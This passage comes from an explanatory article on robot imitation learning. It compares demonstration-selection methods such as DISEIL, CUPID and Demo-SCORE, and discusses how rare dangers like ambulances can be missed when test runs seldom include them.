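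They tested DISEIL on five simulated tasks, each with either camera images or exact positions as input, which makes 10 settings. After 20 new demonstrations, DISEIL had the highest average success rate in all 10, with one tie. Its lead over the best competing method averaged 2.80 percentage points and ranged from 0 to 5.6. In three settings, they also varied how the next failure to correct was chosen:

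| | Grid world, images | Pushing a block, positions | Opening a door, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new demonstrations | 47.0% | 46.2% | 43.1% |
| Random failure | 89.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% |
| Failure with the highest loss | 89.1% | 92.0% | 81.8% |
| Best competing method | 89.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% |
| DISEIL | 91.3% | 96.1% | 88.6% |

Grouping the failures seems to matter most. Removing it lowered success by 4.37 points on average, compared with 1.33 points for removing the language model that writes the requests. In the same three settings, DISEIL's average lead was 9.07 points with 10 demonstrations and 2.87 with 20, so choosing demonstrations carefully helps most when there are few of them.

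*Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same kind of repair to large pretrained policies. It searches for object positions where a policy tends to fail and collects new demonstrations there.

These repairs are based on the assumption that a policy fails because demonstrations are missing. Khanal and colleagues acknowledge that DISEIL can't distinguish missing demonstrations from a failure to learn behaviour that was demonstrated. In the second case, the policy may need a different feature or a more flexible network, and more demonstrations could be wasted.

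The expert may also lack the needed skill. The experts were scripted or trained programs in every task except the grid world, where a person demonstrated. The program that pushed the block could rotate it in only one direction, so the team excluded starting positions that required rotating it the other way. Otherwise, the policy would presumably have kept failing from those positions, and DISEIL would have kept requesting help the expert couldn't give.

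### Dangers that rarely appear in test runs

Outcomes provide evidence only about situations that occur in the tests. If one drive in 100 involves an ambulance, 25 test drives have a 78% chance of never encountering one. A 95% chance of encountering at least one requires about 300 drives.

If the tests include no ambulances, CUPID could easily give a very low rank to the recording of the driver who pulled over, because stopping at the roadside is useless in ordinary drives. Demo-SCORE might discard the recording even if the tests did include ambulances. Its classifier receives only the robot's own state, which for a car would be something like speed and steering angle. In that data, a correct stop for an ambulance may look the same as a stop in a failed drive. Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE can reduce the range of states a policy has learned to handle, and recommend using it only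 in the final stage of training.

DISEIL would at least count a drive that blocked an ambulance as a failure. But if this happened once while ordinary failures were common, a group of one would usually be too small to qualify for a demonstration. The six numbers also don't record whether an ambulance was present, so the clustering might group this failure with ordinary ones that began at a similar position. Designers could stage encounters with ambulances in the tests, which could show that the one correct recording is useful, but they would have to know about the danger beforehand.
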